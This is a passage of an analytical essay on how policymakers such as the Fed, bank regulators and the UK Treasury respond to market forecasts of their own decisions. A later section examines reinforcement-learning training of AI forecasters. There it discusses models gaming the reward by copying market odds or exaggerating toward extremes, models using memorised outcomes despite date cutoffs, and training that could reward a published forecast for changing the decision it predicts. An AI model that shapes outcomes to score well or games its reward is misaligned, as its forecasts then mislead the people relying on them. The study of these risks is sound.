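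Giving less guidance would help a central bank stop following market forecasts if officials follow them mainly to avoid contradicting themselves. Officials who have promised nothing can disappoint investors without going back on their word. In Vissing-Jorgensen's account, market expectations constrain the Committee only when officials helped to create them. Warsh's complaint about quasi-commitments and the experience of 2021 both fit that account.

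Warsh's plan could also make the Fed pay more attention to markets. He wants prices to contain more independent information so that officials can learn from them. If he succeeds, officials should respond more to prices, including those that forecast their own decisions. That might improve policy, but a price distorted by one large fund could then mislead the Committee more.

Brooks (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, argues in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* that the bond market had already influenced Warsh by August. Brooks thinks long-term Treasury yields had risen so much after the July meeting that Warsh had to sound tough in Jackson Hole to bring them under control. Brooks had predicted the tone of the speech, which gives the explanation some support. But annual inflation was 3.7%, so Warsh could have given the same message in a calm market. Even if Brooks is right,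 the pressure came from long-term yields, which depend on much more than investors' forecast of the next decision.

### The decisions since June

The table compares market prices before each meeting with the Committee's decision.

| Meeting in 2026 | What prices implied beforehand | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 16–17 | No change, with a first rise in early 2027 | Hold at 3.5–3.75% | 12–0 |
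| July 28–29 | About a one-in-three chance of a rise | Hold at 3.5–3.75% | 9–3; Hammack, Kashkari and Logan wanted a rise |
| September 15–16 | High odds of a quarter-point rise | Rise to 3.75–4% | 12–0 |
| October 27–28 | A rise unlikely | Hold at 3.75–4% | 10–2; Cook and Hammack wanted a rise |
| December 8–9 | A rise very likely | Due December 9 | Not yet held |

In July, investors saw a one-in-three chance of a quarter-point rise, which equals an average expected rise of about 8 basis points. The hold was therefore a surprise of about −8 basis points, much larger than the average error of one basis point that Diercks and colleagues found for futures since 2022, so the decision was harder to predict than usual.

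The market's forecast was too uncertain to put much pressure on the Committee in July. In the model of a choice between no change and a quarter-point rise, with a surprise weight of 0.25, a one-third market probability of a rise lifts the threshold for raising rates only from 12.5 basis points to 13.9. The forecast would have changed the decision only if the rise the economy needed was between those two figures.

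The July minutes show that officials did consider market expectations. Various participants suggested that financial conditions had tightened since June, partly because investors expected the Committee to tighten policy soon. The forecast was already having some of the effect of a rate rise, which may have made it easier to wait. But that effect could disappear if the expected rise never came, so officials had a reason to raise rates eventually, even if they did not mind surprising investors.

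At the time of that meeting, futures prices implied a full quarter-point rise by September, while the median respondent to the New York Fed's survey expected no change in 2026 or 2027. The Committee raised its rate in September, but this is only weak evidence that officials follow prices more than surveys, because seven weeks of news arrived between the two meetings.

By September, all nine members who had voted for a hold in July supported a rise, which the market had been pricing in since July. Many officials had already given another reason for raising rates, saying in July that they would probably need to tighten policy if inflation did not decline. Warsh acknowledged in August that the summer's inflation figures had been better than expected, which may make the change look like deference to the market, but he did not think the underlying trend had meaningfully improved. He also said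 that hiring and business investment had strengthened. Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* that the rise risked a conflict with President Trump, who has long demanded lower rates.

Before the October meeting, futures prices implied a low chance of an immediate rate rise and a higher chance of one in December (EconoTimes, *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike*, 2026). The next report on the Fed's preferred measure of inflation was due the morning after the decision, which gave members an economic reason to wait. The minutes came out three weeks later, and TD Bank took them as a sign of more rises (ActionForex, *FOMC Minutes Reveal Broad Support for Further Hikes Despite October Pause*, 2026). Investors can therefore still learn about the Committee's plans from its minutes, even when its statement gives little guidance.

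An early estimate put the chance of a December rise at 90.9%, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week’s Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026). By December 4, contract prices implied that the Fed was almost certain to raise its rate by at least a quarter point. If we treat the market as certain of a quarter-point rise, a bank with a surprise weight of 0.25 would raise its rate whenever the economy needed a rise of more than 8.3 basis points. December is therefore a better test of deference than July was. We would learn little from a rise, because the economy may well need one, but a hold would be strong evidence that the Committee was willing to surprise investors, at least at this meeting.

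### What can so few meetings show?

All four completed meetings ended with the outcome that market prices had implied was most likely. Always predicting no change would have been right at three of them.

Four matches in a row are weak evidence that the Fed defers to market forecasts. Suppose a Fed that ignored the forecasts would still match them 90% of the time, because the Fed and the market respond to the same data, and a deferential Fed would match them 97% of the time. The chance of four straight matches would be 66% if the Fed ignored the forecasts and 89% if it deferred to them. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the Fed is deferential at about 57%. At these rates, it would take 31 consecutive matches to make deference ten times as likely as indifference. If the Fed follows its planned meeting schedule and makes six decisions a year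 after 2028, the 31st match would come in 2031, after Warsh's four-year term as chair.

A mismatch would be more informative. A single one would make indifference about three times as likely relative to deference as it was before.

Less guidance and less deference to market forecasts should each make surprises larger, so the size of the surprises cannot separate their effects. It also could not explain why surprises shrank after 1994.

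Comparing 2026 with earlier years would also be difficult because so much else changed. The Fed got a new chair, the conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices, and the Committee went from considering cuts to raising its rate. Any of these could have made decisions harder to predict.

The other central banks have not adopted Warsh's reforms, so their surprises over the same period could help show how much of any change was due to global events. The test of late news would also help, because the Fed should respond more fully to late news if it defers less to market forecasts, but not if it only gives less guidance. The transcripts of the 2026 meetings will not appear until about 2032.

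## Do other policymakers act on forecasts in the same way?

Rate meetings are rare, so evidence from other policymakers would help. Bank regulators, finance ministers and presidents also look at forecasts before they decide. A futures price before a Fed meeting is a forecast of the decision itself, but these policymakers usually look at forecasts of consequences, such as a bank's share price for what will happen to the bank, or an official projection of government borrowing for what will happen to the public finances.

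Suppose forecasters predict both whether a bank will fail and whether the regulator will rescue it. If a high forecast of failure leads the regulator to step in, that forecast helps to prevent the failure. The regulator can step in without looking at the rescue forecast. But the rescue forecast can still affect the decision indirectly, because investors who expect a rescue will pay more for the bank's shares.

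### When a weak bank and a sound bank have the same price

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies officials and company directors who use share prices to decide whether to step in. A low share price may reveal that a firm is in trouble. But if investors expect someone to fix the trouble, the price falls less and the trouble is harder to detect.

Suppose a bank's shares will be worth either 50 or 70 without help, and a rescue would add 20. Rescues are costly, so the regulator wants one only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than 60. Investors know the bank's condition, but the regulator does not.

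| Bank | Share value without rescue | Share value with rescue | Price if investors expect a rescue of the weak bank only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Sound | 70 | 90 | 70 |

If the regulator rescues only the weak bank, as it wants to, both banks trade at 70 and it cannot tell from the price which one is weak. With no other information, it would have to treat them alike. But if it rescued both, the weak bank's shares would be worth 70 and the other's 90, and if it rescued neither, they would be worth 50 and 70. Because the prices would then differ, the regulator could identify the weak bank, and investors would again expect it to rescue only that one. No set of prices is consistent with what the regulator would do after seeing them. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading, because dealers would lose money at any price they offered.

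The regulator can solve this problem by inspecting the bank. If the inspection estimates the bank's value without a rescue to within 9 points, an estimate of 57 is compatible with 50 but not with 70. If it is accurate only to within 12 points, an estimate of 60 is compatible with both. In general, the inspection's maximum error must be less than half of the value a rescue adds. The price narrows the possibilities to two, but the regulator still needs the inspection to tell which is correct, so market information is a poor substitute for the regulator's own.

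There is some evidence that investors anticipate help. Bond and colleagues cite research that found the price of weaker banks' debt rose when examiners gave the banks unexpectedly poor ratings.

Bond and colleagues also propose a prediction market on the rescue itself. If the bank's shares trade at 70, the bank is weak when the market puts the chance of a rescue at 100% and sound when it puts the chance at zero. They point out that fed funds futures already provide a market of this kind for monetary policy.

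This remedy makes the regulator depend on a forecast of its own decision. Suppose a large trader pushed the forecast chance of a rescue to 100% when the bank was sound, and the share price stayed at 70. The regulator would mistake the bank for a weak one and rescue it, and the trader's contracts would pay out. This can't happen in the model, because every price in it reflects what investors know, but a real regulator would have to worry about it.

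### When do prices stay informative?

The example depends on a rescue that adds a fixed amount. If the regulator instead made up half of any shortfall below 60, a bank worth 50 without help would trade at 55 and one worth 40 would trade at 50. A stronger bank would always have a higher price, so the regulator could infer the bank's strength from its price. Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, derives a general condition for this, which is roughly that the asset's value after the policy response must still rise with the bank's strength.

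Siemroth also finds that random trading can make prices informative in settings like Bernanke and Woodford's, where they otherwise would not be. If prices reflect everything investors know, investors gain nothing by trading on that knowledge. Some random trading lets them keep an advantage, which gives them a reason to trade.

*Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) considers investors who each know a little about a bank and dislike risk. An investor who buys the bank's shares may find that it is weaker than expected. If the regulator will discover this for itself and help, the investor has less to lose and can trade more, so the price reflects more of what investors know. If the regulator takes its information from the price instead, investors lose this protection and trade less, which makes the price less informative.

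For moderate rescues, a regulator should therefore commit in advance to relying on prices somewhat less than will seem best once it sees them. Bond and Goldstein suggest that an official overconfident in their own information would do this naturally. The published version, Bond and Goldstein (2015), also concludes that governments should sometimes limit their reliance on prices.

The advice reverses if the regulator closes weak banks instead of helping them. The regulator's private information then adds to investors' risk, and prices become more informative when the regulator relies on them more.

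### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A central bank that dislikes surprises tends to make forecasts of its decisions come true, but forecasts of trouble tend to fail when people act to prevent it. Levmore (2026) gives the example, in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, of a teacher who warns a student that they are likely to fail an exam. The student studies harder and passes, so the teacher looks like a poor forecaster and may find it harder to persuade the next student.

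The teacher could instead say that the student will fail without more study. This warning remains correct even if the student studies and passes. Like the forecast that Woodford's central bank needed, it assumes that nobody changes what they are doing. British governments receive such forecasts before every budget.

### Fitting a budget to a forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is Britain's official fiscal forecaster and independent of ministers. The government's main fiscal rule in 2025 required tax and other revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. The OBR forecasts the margin by which the government will meet the rule, which British politicians call headroom.

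The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) describes how this worked before the budget of November 26, 2025. The OBR sent fiscal forecasts without new budget measures to the finance minister, Chancellor Rachel Reeves, on October 3, 20 and 31. On November 4 the Treasury sent back a provisional package of taxes and spending. The OBR calculated its effects, and further exchanges followed until November 21.

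The forecast had clearly influenced policy that spring. Michael Simmons reported in *The Spectator* that Reeves would have missed the rule by more than £4 billion in March 2025 without new measures. After spending cuts she had £9.9 billion of headroom, almost exactly what she had left herself the previous autumn. *Civil Service World* reported that the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) had warned that policy was "seemingly being fine-tuned" to an arbitrary margin.

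The match is better evidence of influence than anything in the Fed's record. If the OBR's forecast had mistakenly been £5 billion more optimistic, Reeves could have cut £5 billion less and kept the same margin. She would probably have done so, since she had no independent reason to want £9.9 billion.

In November the adjustment was less mechanical. Headroom had fallen from about £10 billion to £4 billion before new measures. The budget raised taxes by £26 billion and spending by £11 billion in 2029–30, and headroom rose to £22 billion. David Miles of the OBR told the Treasury Committee that the £4 billion left out about £7 billion of welfare decisions the government had already reversed (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Reeves therefore had to raise money to meet the rule, but she chose how much headroom to leave.

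Even with the larger margin, the OBR estimated that the government had only a 59% chance of meeting its rule, compared with 54% in March. The median gap between the OBR's four-year borrowing forecasts and the eventual result is £54 billion, more than twice the new headroom, so the forecast Reeves was adjusting taxes to meet would probably be wrong by more than the whole adjustment.

Investors were also trying to predict the budget, and many expected Reeves to raise income tax rates. Government bond prices moved sharply on November 13 and 14 as news emerged that she had dropped the idea. Some reports attributed her decision to better news from the OBR, but Miles said that the OBR had sent no good news after October 31 and that he could not say what had caused the decision. A finance minister with a high surprise weight would have been reluctant to depart from what investors expected, as Reeves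 did.

Investors' expectations of the budget can also affect the OBR's forecast through interest rates. If investors expect higher taxes, they may accept lower yields on government bonds. The OBR then forecasts lower interest costs and more headroom, which weakens the case for raising taxes. This effect could not have influenced the choice in mid-November, because the OBR had decided in July to use interest rates from the ten working days to October 21.

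### What happened when headroom was larger

The government then tried to make policy less sensitive to each forecast. HM Treasury's *Chancellor announces date of Spring Forecast* (2025) said that the OBR would not assess the main fiscal rule in March 2026. According to the IFS, Reeves made no tax or spending changes on the day of that forecast. But she had little need to act. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, reported that the forecast showed a current surplus of £24 billion in 2029–30.

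The October 2026 budget was a better test because the news was bad. The OBR calculated that conflict in the Middle East had reduced headroom by more than £8 billion, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). Before the budget, the Resolution Foundation's *Hitting the buffers* (2026) urged the new chancellor, John Healey, to rebuild the margin to at least £20 billion. Healey left it at £15 billion and rejected broad tax rises. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) explained that this was the purpose of a buffer.

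When the March 2025 forecast showed the government breaking its rule, Reeves restored her margin in full. Healey accepted a smaller margin in October 2026, when the rule was not in danger. Two budgets by different chancellors cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that a bad forecast has most influence when it shows the government breaking its rule.

A longer record shows that chancellors also respond differently to good and bad news. *Chancellors' responses to economic news* (Emmerson, Stockton and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 budgets and similar events since 2010. When the forecast for borrowing worsened, chancellors announced measures that offset 27% of the deterioration on average. When it improved, they used 60% of the gain for higher spending or lower taxes.

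Suppose one forecast is £10 billion worse than expected and the next is £10 billion better. At these rates, the chancellor offsets £2.7 billion of the first change, so planned borrowing rises by £7.3 billion. The chancellor then spends £6 billion of the second, so planned borrowing falls by only £4 billion. Although the two forecast changes cancel out, the government now plans to borrow £3.3 billion more than it did at the start.

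The OBR cannot correct for this habit, because it has to take the government's stated policy as given. In simulations based on past behaviour, Emmerson and colleagues found only a one-in-ten chance that borrowing would be below the OBR's forecast. If the OBR predicted chancellors' future decisions, its borrowing forecasts might be more accurate, but a chancellor could no longer use them to see what would happen under current plans.

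Chancellors therefore respond to a forecast of their policies' consequences. Someone answering the question "Will the budget raise income tax rates?" should pay close attention to the OBR, but their answer has no obvious way to affect the budget. It would be much easier to predict whether the OBR will forecast that the rule is met. In March 2025 it did, even though its forecast before measures had shown a miss, because Reeves saw that earlier forecast in time to take measures that changed it.

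### The tariff pause of April 2025

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly all of America's trading partners. The S&P 500 share index fell about 12% over the next four trading days. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds first fell below 4%, as yields often do when investors are worried, then rose to about 4.5% by early April 9. That day, hours after the higher country-specific tariffs took effect, Trump paused most of them for 90 days. He kept a general tariff of 10% and raised the rate on Chinese goods.

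Officials gave different accounts of the bond market's role in the pause. Trump told reporters that people had been getting "yippy", and that he had been watching the bond market and saw them becoming "queasy". Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, said the next day that the bond market had added some urgency to a decision already on its way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the pause as the president's strategy all along and pointed to the many countries that wanted to negotiate.

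Trump's remarks are good evidence that markets affected at least the timing. Bessent had a reason to play this down, since trading partners who thought falling markets would force a retreat could wait for one.

But Treasury yields probably rose partly because some investors who had borrowed to buy the bonds were selling them to raise cash. Higher yields also increase the government's interest costs and can cause problems in other markets. Trump may therefore have reacted to damage that was already happening, as well as to investors' forecasts of the tariffs' later effects.

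In either case, he was not following a forecast that he would pause the tariffs. Such a forecast would have reduced the pressure on him. On April 7, a false report that he was considering a 90-day pause sent share prices up by several percent within minutes, and they fell back when the White House denied it.

For example, suppose shares would fall by 20% if investors were sure the tariffs would stay, and not at all if they were sure of a pause. If they think a pause has a 50% chance, shares fall by 10%. Suppose also that the president will pause the tariffs if the fall exceeds some limit, and that investors think this limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20%. A fall of 10% then has a 50% chance of leading to a pause, so the forecast of 50% is self-consistent.

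If commentators persuade investors that a pause has an 80% chance, shares fall by only 4%, and the actual chance of a pause drops to 20%. A higher forecast here makes the decision less likely, even though the president looks only at share prices. The effect is the opposite with a central bank that dislikes surprises.

This argument became popular in May 2025, after the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong described a "TACO trade", short for "Trump always chickens out". Investors who believed the slogan would buy whenever a new tariff threat pushed prices down, which would give Trump less reason to withdraw the threat. The slogan could also have influenced Trump directly. He called a reporter's question about it nasty that month, and a president who resents being thought predictable might keep a tariff to prove the forecast wrong.

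The loss of market pressure might only delay a retreat. If the tariffs stayed in place, investors would realize they had been too confident, and prices would fall further. A forecast that Trump would pause a tariff within a week could then fail because investors believed it, while a forecast of a pause within six months could still come true.

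## What does an AI learn when rate decisions are among its training questions?

Developers now train language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to forecast events by rewarding them for accurate probabilities on questions whose answers later became known. Rate decisions suit this training because the answer is public and rarely in dispute. But the reward does not depend on how the model reached its forecast, and the easiest way to forecast a rate decision is to repeat the market's odds.

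### How developers train a forecaster

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, began with 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each one they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave a language model headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and stated a probability p. Its reward was

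−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average squared error over many questions is the Brier score, and a lower score is better. A training program then adjusted the model to make highly rewarded reasoning more likely, a process called reinforcement learning. The model met each question only once, because on a second pass it could have learned the answer.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q.

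One outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, so many training methods compare several answers to the same question. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question about a rate rise whose true chance is 75%. The next table shows each answer's reward minus the average reward of all four.

| Model's answer | If the Fed raises | If the Fed holds | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.01 |
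| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.01 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.01 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.01 |

Any single decision favours an extreme answer. Over many such questions, 70% and 80% come out ahead, and the model moves toward 75%.

A popular method called GRPO also divides these differences by their standard deviation. In the example, this would make 90% the best-rewarded answer, because the division shrinks the occasional large penalty relative to the frequent small gains. Turtel and colleagues saw this effect, with 39.3% of forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale when they used the division and 7.9% when they didn't. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also subtracts the average but skips the division, to preserve the incentive for honesty. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that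 such training should produce calibrated forecasters in principle but makes calibration worse in practice.

Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 automatically generated training questions and combined seven answers per question. Their model then had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and the Polymarket price scored 0.151.

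*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write about 52,000 training questions from news articles. Most of the questions ask for a name or a place. The training rewarded correct answers as well as good probabilities, because a model trained on the Brier score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training an open model on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

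In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model runs its own web searches during training, and filters remove anything from after the question's cutoff date. After training on 2,113 Polymarket questions, a small model had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.250 that always answering 50% would earn. The questions were hard, and the models could not see the market price, which scored 0.189.

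### Are rate decisions among the questions?

Rate decisions appear in current benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. *LEAF* (2026) presents a Fed decision from late 2025 as a case study. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an 88% chance of a quarter-point cut, and the Fed made one. The model's answer cited the officials' median projection, a weakening labour market, and market prices that implied 48 basis points of cuts over the rest of the year. Because these agreed, it described a cut as "the overwhelming base case".

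In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), models see current prices and trade on Polymarket questions, including "Fed rate hike in 2025?" and "Fed emergency rate cut in 2025?" *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,568 Polymarket events for training and testing, and one of its prompts uses a Fed rate cut as the worked example. *FedSight AI* (2025) forecasts only Fed decisions. Its AI agents study economic data and officials' speeches, then debate and vote as a committee would. It reports 93.75% accuracy on recent meetings, equivalent to 15 right out of 16.

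However, rate questions are probably a small share of general-purpose question sets. Nel (2025) tested models on 300 Kalshi questions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, of which four were about economics and eight about finance, and kept at most two questions from any recurring series. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numeric answers, which excludes "What will the policy rate be?", but the 2,000 yes-or-no questions they added from the forecasting site Metaculus could include rate decisions. Turtel and colleagues do not report how many of their Polymarket questions concern central banks.

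Difficulty filters remove many of the remaining rate questions. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90% at the cutoff. A question about the December 2026 rise would be removed if the cutoff were in late November, when the price was 95%, but might be kept if the cutoff were earlier.

Even a set with hundreds of rate questions would cover few independent decisions. The Fed held eleven scheduled meetings between August 2024 and December 2025. A developer could write dozens of questions about each, with different cutoff dates and sizes of rate change, but they would all depend on the same eleven votes, none of which was for a rise.

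### What past decisions reward

When a developer trains a model on a past decision, the model's answer cannot change the outcome, so this training does not directly reward the model for influencing decisions. An exaggerated forecast also cannot make the outcome more predictable, although it did with the biased coin.

Past questions do reward reproducing the market's odds. Suppose the market gives the eventual decision a 95% chance before each of many meetings, and is right 95% of the time. A model that copies this price has an expected Brier score of

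0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

A model that reached 95% independently by studying inflation and employment would also score 0.0475, as would a model that knew nothing about the economy but had learned how rarely the committee goes against investors' expectations. The score depends only on the probability and the outcome, so it cannot distinguish between these models.

Insight beyond the market's would improve the score only slightly. Suppose another model correctly assigns a 99% chance at four-fifths of these meetings and 79% at the rest. The average is still 95%, and the model's expected score is 0.0411. Copying the price improves the score by 0.2025 over always answering 50%, and the extra insight adds only 0.0064. It would take about 350 meetings, or more than 40 years at eight meetings a year, for that added gain to reach twice its standard error.

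Models rely on the market price when they have it. When Afifi and colleagues made it available, every model's forecasts converged toward the market's, and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the Brier scores of the large commercial models by 0.055 to 0.075, several times as much as any improvement from training. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the market or crowd estimate the most powerful single input for questions that have one.

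Some developers train models to match market prices. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used the current prices of Polymarket's 512 highest-volume questions as the correct answers. Levy chose prices because outcomes are noisy. The right forecast of rolling a six is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, an outcome-based reward favours the answer 100%. A price is a steadier target. In Levy's best-known result, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, but this doesn't measure how well either model predicted what happened.

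*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes basing rewards on market prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance, because prices can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. If the market puts a rate rise at 95% and the true chance is 80%, rewards based on outcomes will favour a forecast of 80% in the long run, while rewards based on the price will always favour 95%.

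Hiding the price doesn't remove the market's view from the training material. Journalists quote futures odds in most articles about an approaching Fed meeting, and Turtel and colleagues gave their model headlines. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, but their other filters screen for information from after the cutoff, so an earlier article saying that traders expect a rate rise would probably get through.

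A model may learn from such articles that decisions follow the consensus. This is accurate, since every Fed decision since 2022 has matched the outcome that Kalshi traders favoured on the eve of the meeting. But it would be accurate whether the Fed defers to investors or both follow the same data. The difference would matter if, as in the earlier example, a large fund's trades cut the implied chance of a rise from 60% to zero. A model that had learned "the Fed does what investors expect" would forecast a hold, while one that had learned the Fed's reaction function would still put the chance of a rise near 60%. Past meetings include few cases like this, so training does little to favour one rule over the other.

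A model might also remember the decision. Developers try to prevent this by using questions that resolved after the model's knowledge ends. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) shows why. It gave models economic data from November 2008, told them to use only knowledge from before late 2005, and asked for the Fed's rate a year later. It also presented the same data with a false date, because a model that used only the data would give the same answer for both dates. With the true date, one model forecast a cut from 1.0% to 0.5%, and its reasoning mentioned a "systemic financial collapse" that the data didn't describe. The model evidently still used its knowledge of the financial crisis despite the instruction.

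### Training on live questions

Some training now uses questions that are still open. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects about 500 questions each evening, mostly ones expected to resolve the next day. The model searches the web and gives its probabilities, which the system stores. The following evening, the system looks up the answers, calculates the same squared-error reward and updates the model. It discards the questions that have no answer by then, about 36% of the total.

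This prevents the model from remembering or finding the answer, but it can still copy forecasts from Polymarket and Kalshi, which it can look up while it researches. Han and colleagues call the effect of this access on its forecasting an open problem.

A live forecast could in principle affect the outcome, because it is made before the decision. Han and colleagues' system stores its forecasts for training, so a central banker has no obvious way to see them. If a developer published the forecasts, and investors or officials acted on them, the outcome would depend partly on the forecast. Training could then reward a forecast for its effect on the decision as well as for its accuracy.

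How strongly training would reward an AI for making rate decisions easier to predict depends partly on how the rewards are compared. Han and colleagues' system generates four answers to each question and compares their rewards. If a published forecast made a rate decision easier to predict, all four answers would benefit about equally, and the comparison would cancel most of that benefit. A method that compared rewards across different questions would not cancel it in this way.

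### Scoring the model against the market

One partial remedy for copying is to measure how much a model improves on the market price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) includes an artificial competitor that always repeats the market's probability. Ye and colleagues use a measure called Information-α, which has nothing to do with the surprise weight α. If the model gave the actual outcome probability p and the market gave it m, the measure is

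ln p − ln m

A model that copies a market price of 95% for a Fed rate rise always scores zero. If it answers 99% instead, it gains 0.04 when the Fed raises rates and loses 1.61 when the Fed holds. If the true chance is 95%, exaggerating to differ from the market therefore loses 0.04 on average.

The models add little by this measure. All 12 that Ye and colleagues tested had negative averages, even with research tools. Part of the gap may come from information that the market had and the models' news archive lacked, rather than from how well the models reasoned.

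Scoring a model against the market works for evaluation, but it does not stop the model from learning to copy the market price. Suppose a developer sets the model's reward to the market's squared error minus its own. The market's error on a given question is the same whichever answer the model gives, so it adds the same amount to the reward of all four answers in the earlier table and cancels when the training program subtracts their average. The model would learn exactly what it learned without the comparison. A developer could instead reward the model for disagreeing with the price, but that would reward disagreement even when the price is right.

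A model also has very little room to improve on the market's forecast when the price is close to 0% or 100%. In Turtel and colleagues' simulated trading, the model's profit came almost entirely from questions priced between 40% and 60%, and its bets near the extremes did no better than chance. Most Fed decisions are priced near the extremes by the eve of the meeting.

A model that beat the market on rate decisions would not necessarily understand the economy better. It might have learned that investors underestimate how far central banks will go when rates are rising around the world, as Cotton found, or it might have seen a news article with the wrong date. And if the committee follows the market, a good economist could score worse than the market price, like the expert in the earlier example who ignored the market and could only say 50%.

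A more informative test is whether combining the model's forecast with the price predicts outcomes better than the price alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that in heavily traded markets the price was more accurate than the AI's forecast, but the best mixture of the two still gave about a third of the weight to the AI. With a price of 95% and an AI forecast of 80%, this mixture would be 90%. If the model had only copied the price, mixing in its forecast would not improve accuracy.

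Developers could also change the price in the prompt and keep the news the same, much as *Fake Date Tests* changed the date. If a model's answer falls from 95% to 60% when the price does, the model is relying on the price. It could still forecast well, because the price usually contains information that the news does not, but its forecast would be poor evidence of what the economy needs.

### When the Fed changes its behaviour

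The questions in these training sets predate the Fed's reforms of 2026 and cover no decisions made under Kevin Warsh. Chandak and colleagues' news questions end in April 2025 and Thinking Machines' in December 2025. Ye and colleagues' training events end before March 2026 and their test events before June.

A model trained on the earlier decisions may have learned to look for hints in the Committee's statement, which now contains fewer of them. It may also give too much weight to the dot plot, now that the chair has declined to contribute to it. Its training decisions included no rises, so it has not been trained to predict when the Fed will start raising rates.

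Copying market prices could make a model more robust to these changes. If traders adjust to a Fed that communicates less, their prices will reflect the adjustment, and a model that repeats those prices will benefit without new training. A model that had learned its own version of the Fed's reaction function would keep applying it until its developers retrained it or it found evidence of the change in its research.

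The greater danger is a model that has learned to push the market's probabilities too far towards 0 or 100%. Suppose the market's favourite always won in its training data, and the model began turning a one-in-three chance of a rise into 2%. If the true chance is one in three, its expected squared error is 0.32, compared with 0.22 for copying the market price. But a single meeting can easily hide the mistake. In July 2026 the market price implied about a one-in-three chance of a rise, and the Fed held. The exaggerated forecast would have had a squared error of almost zero, against 0.11 for the copied price, and training on that meeting would have strengthened the model's tendency to exaggerate.

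New decisions arrive too slowly to correct such habits quickly. *FutureWorld* can update a model every day, but the Fed meets only a few times a year and plans to meet less often. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards a model for forecasts of the same event made on several successive dates. This gives the model more practice in responding to news, but all the forecasts for one meeting still share one outcome. Developers could add decisions by other central banks, which would help the model learn about monetary policy in general but teach it little about how a quieter Fed behaves.

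## Could an AI's own forecast change a rate decision?

An AI's forecast might affect a rate vote if it is made before the meeting, but training an AI on past decisions cannot change them. Someone would first have to publish the forecast or trade on it, and that would have to move the market price or survey average that officials watch. Officials would then have to see the change and give it some weight when they voted. Fed officials already get briefings on market prices, but nobody has measured how much weight they give them. Whether an AI's forecast could move the price or average at all is a newer question. A central bank could also consult an AI directly.

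### Are AI forecasts good enough to follow?

By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a different set of questions. In late August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, and AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

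Bots still vary widely in quality. Four of Wilson's ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The contests also cover many subjects, so they do not show that an AI can predict the next Fed meeting better than futures traders. But people might follow an AI's rate forecast because of its general record, even if it had no particular skill at predicting the Fed.

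Some organisations already publish AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from three AI forecasting companies, with their reasoning, beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. It covers politics, but a similar page about the Fed would be easy to produce. Published tests of AI on Fed decisions often use past meetings. *FedSight AI*, for example, covers the meetings of 2023 and 2024, so its forecasts came too late to influence those decisions.

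### Do AI traders move prices?

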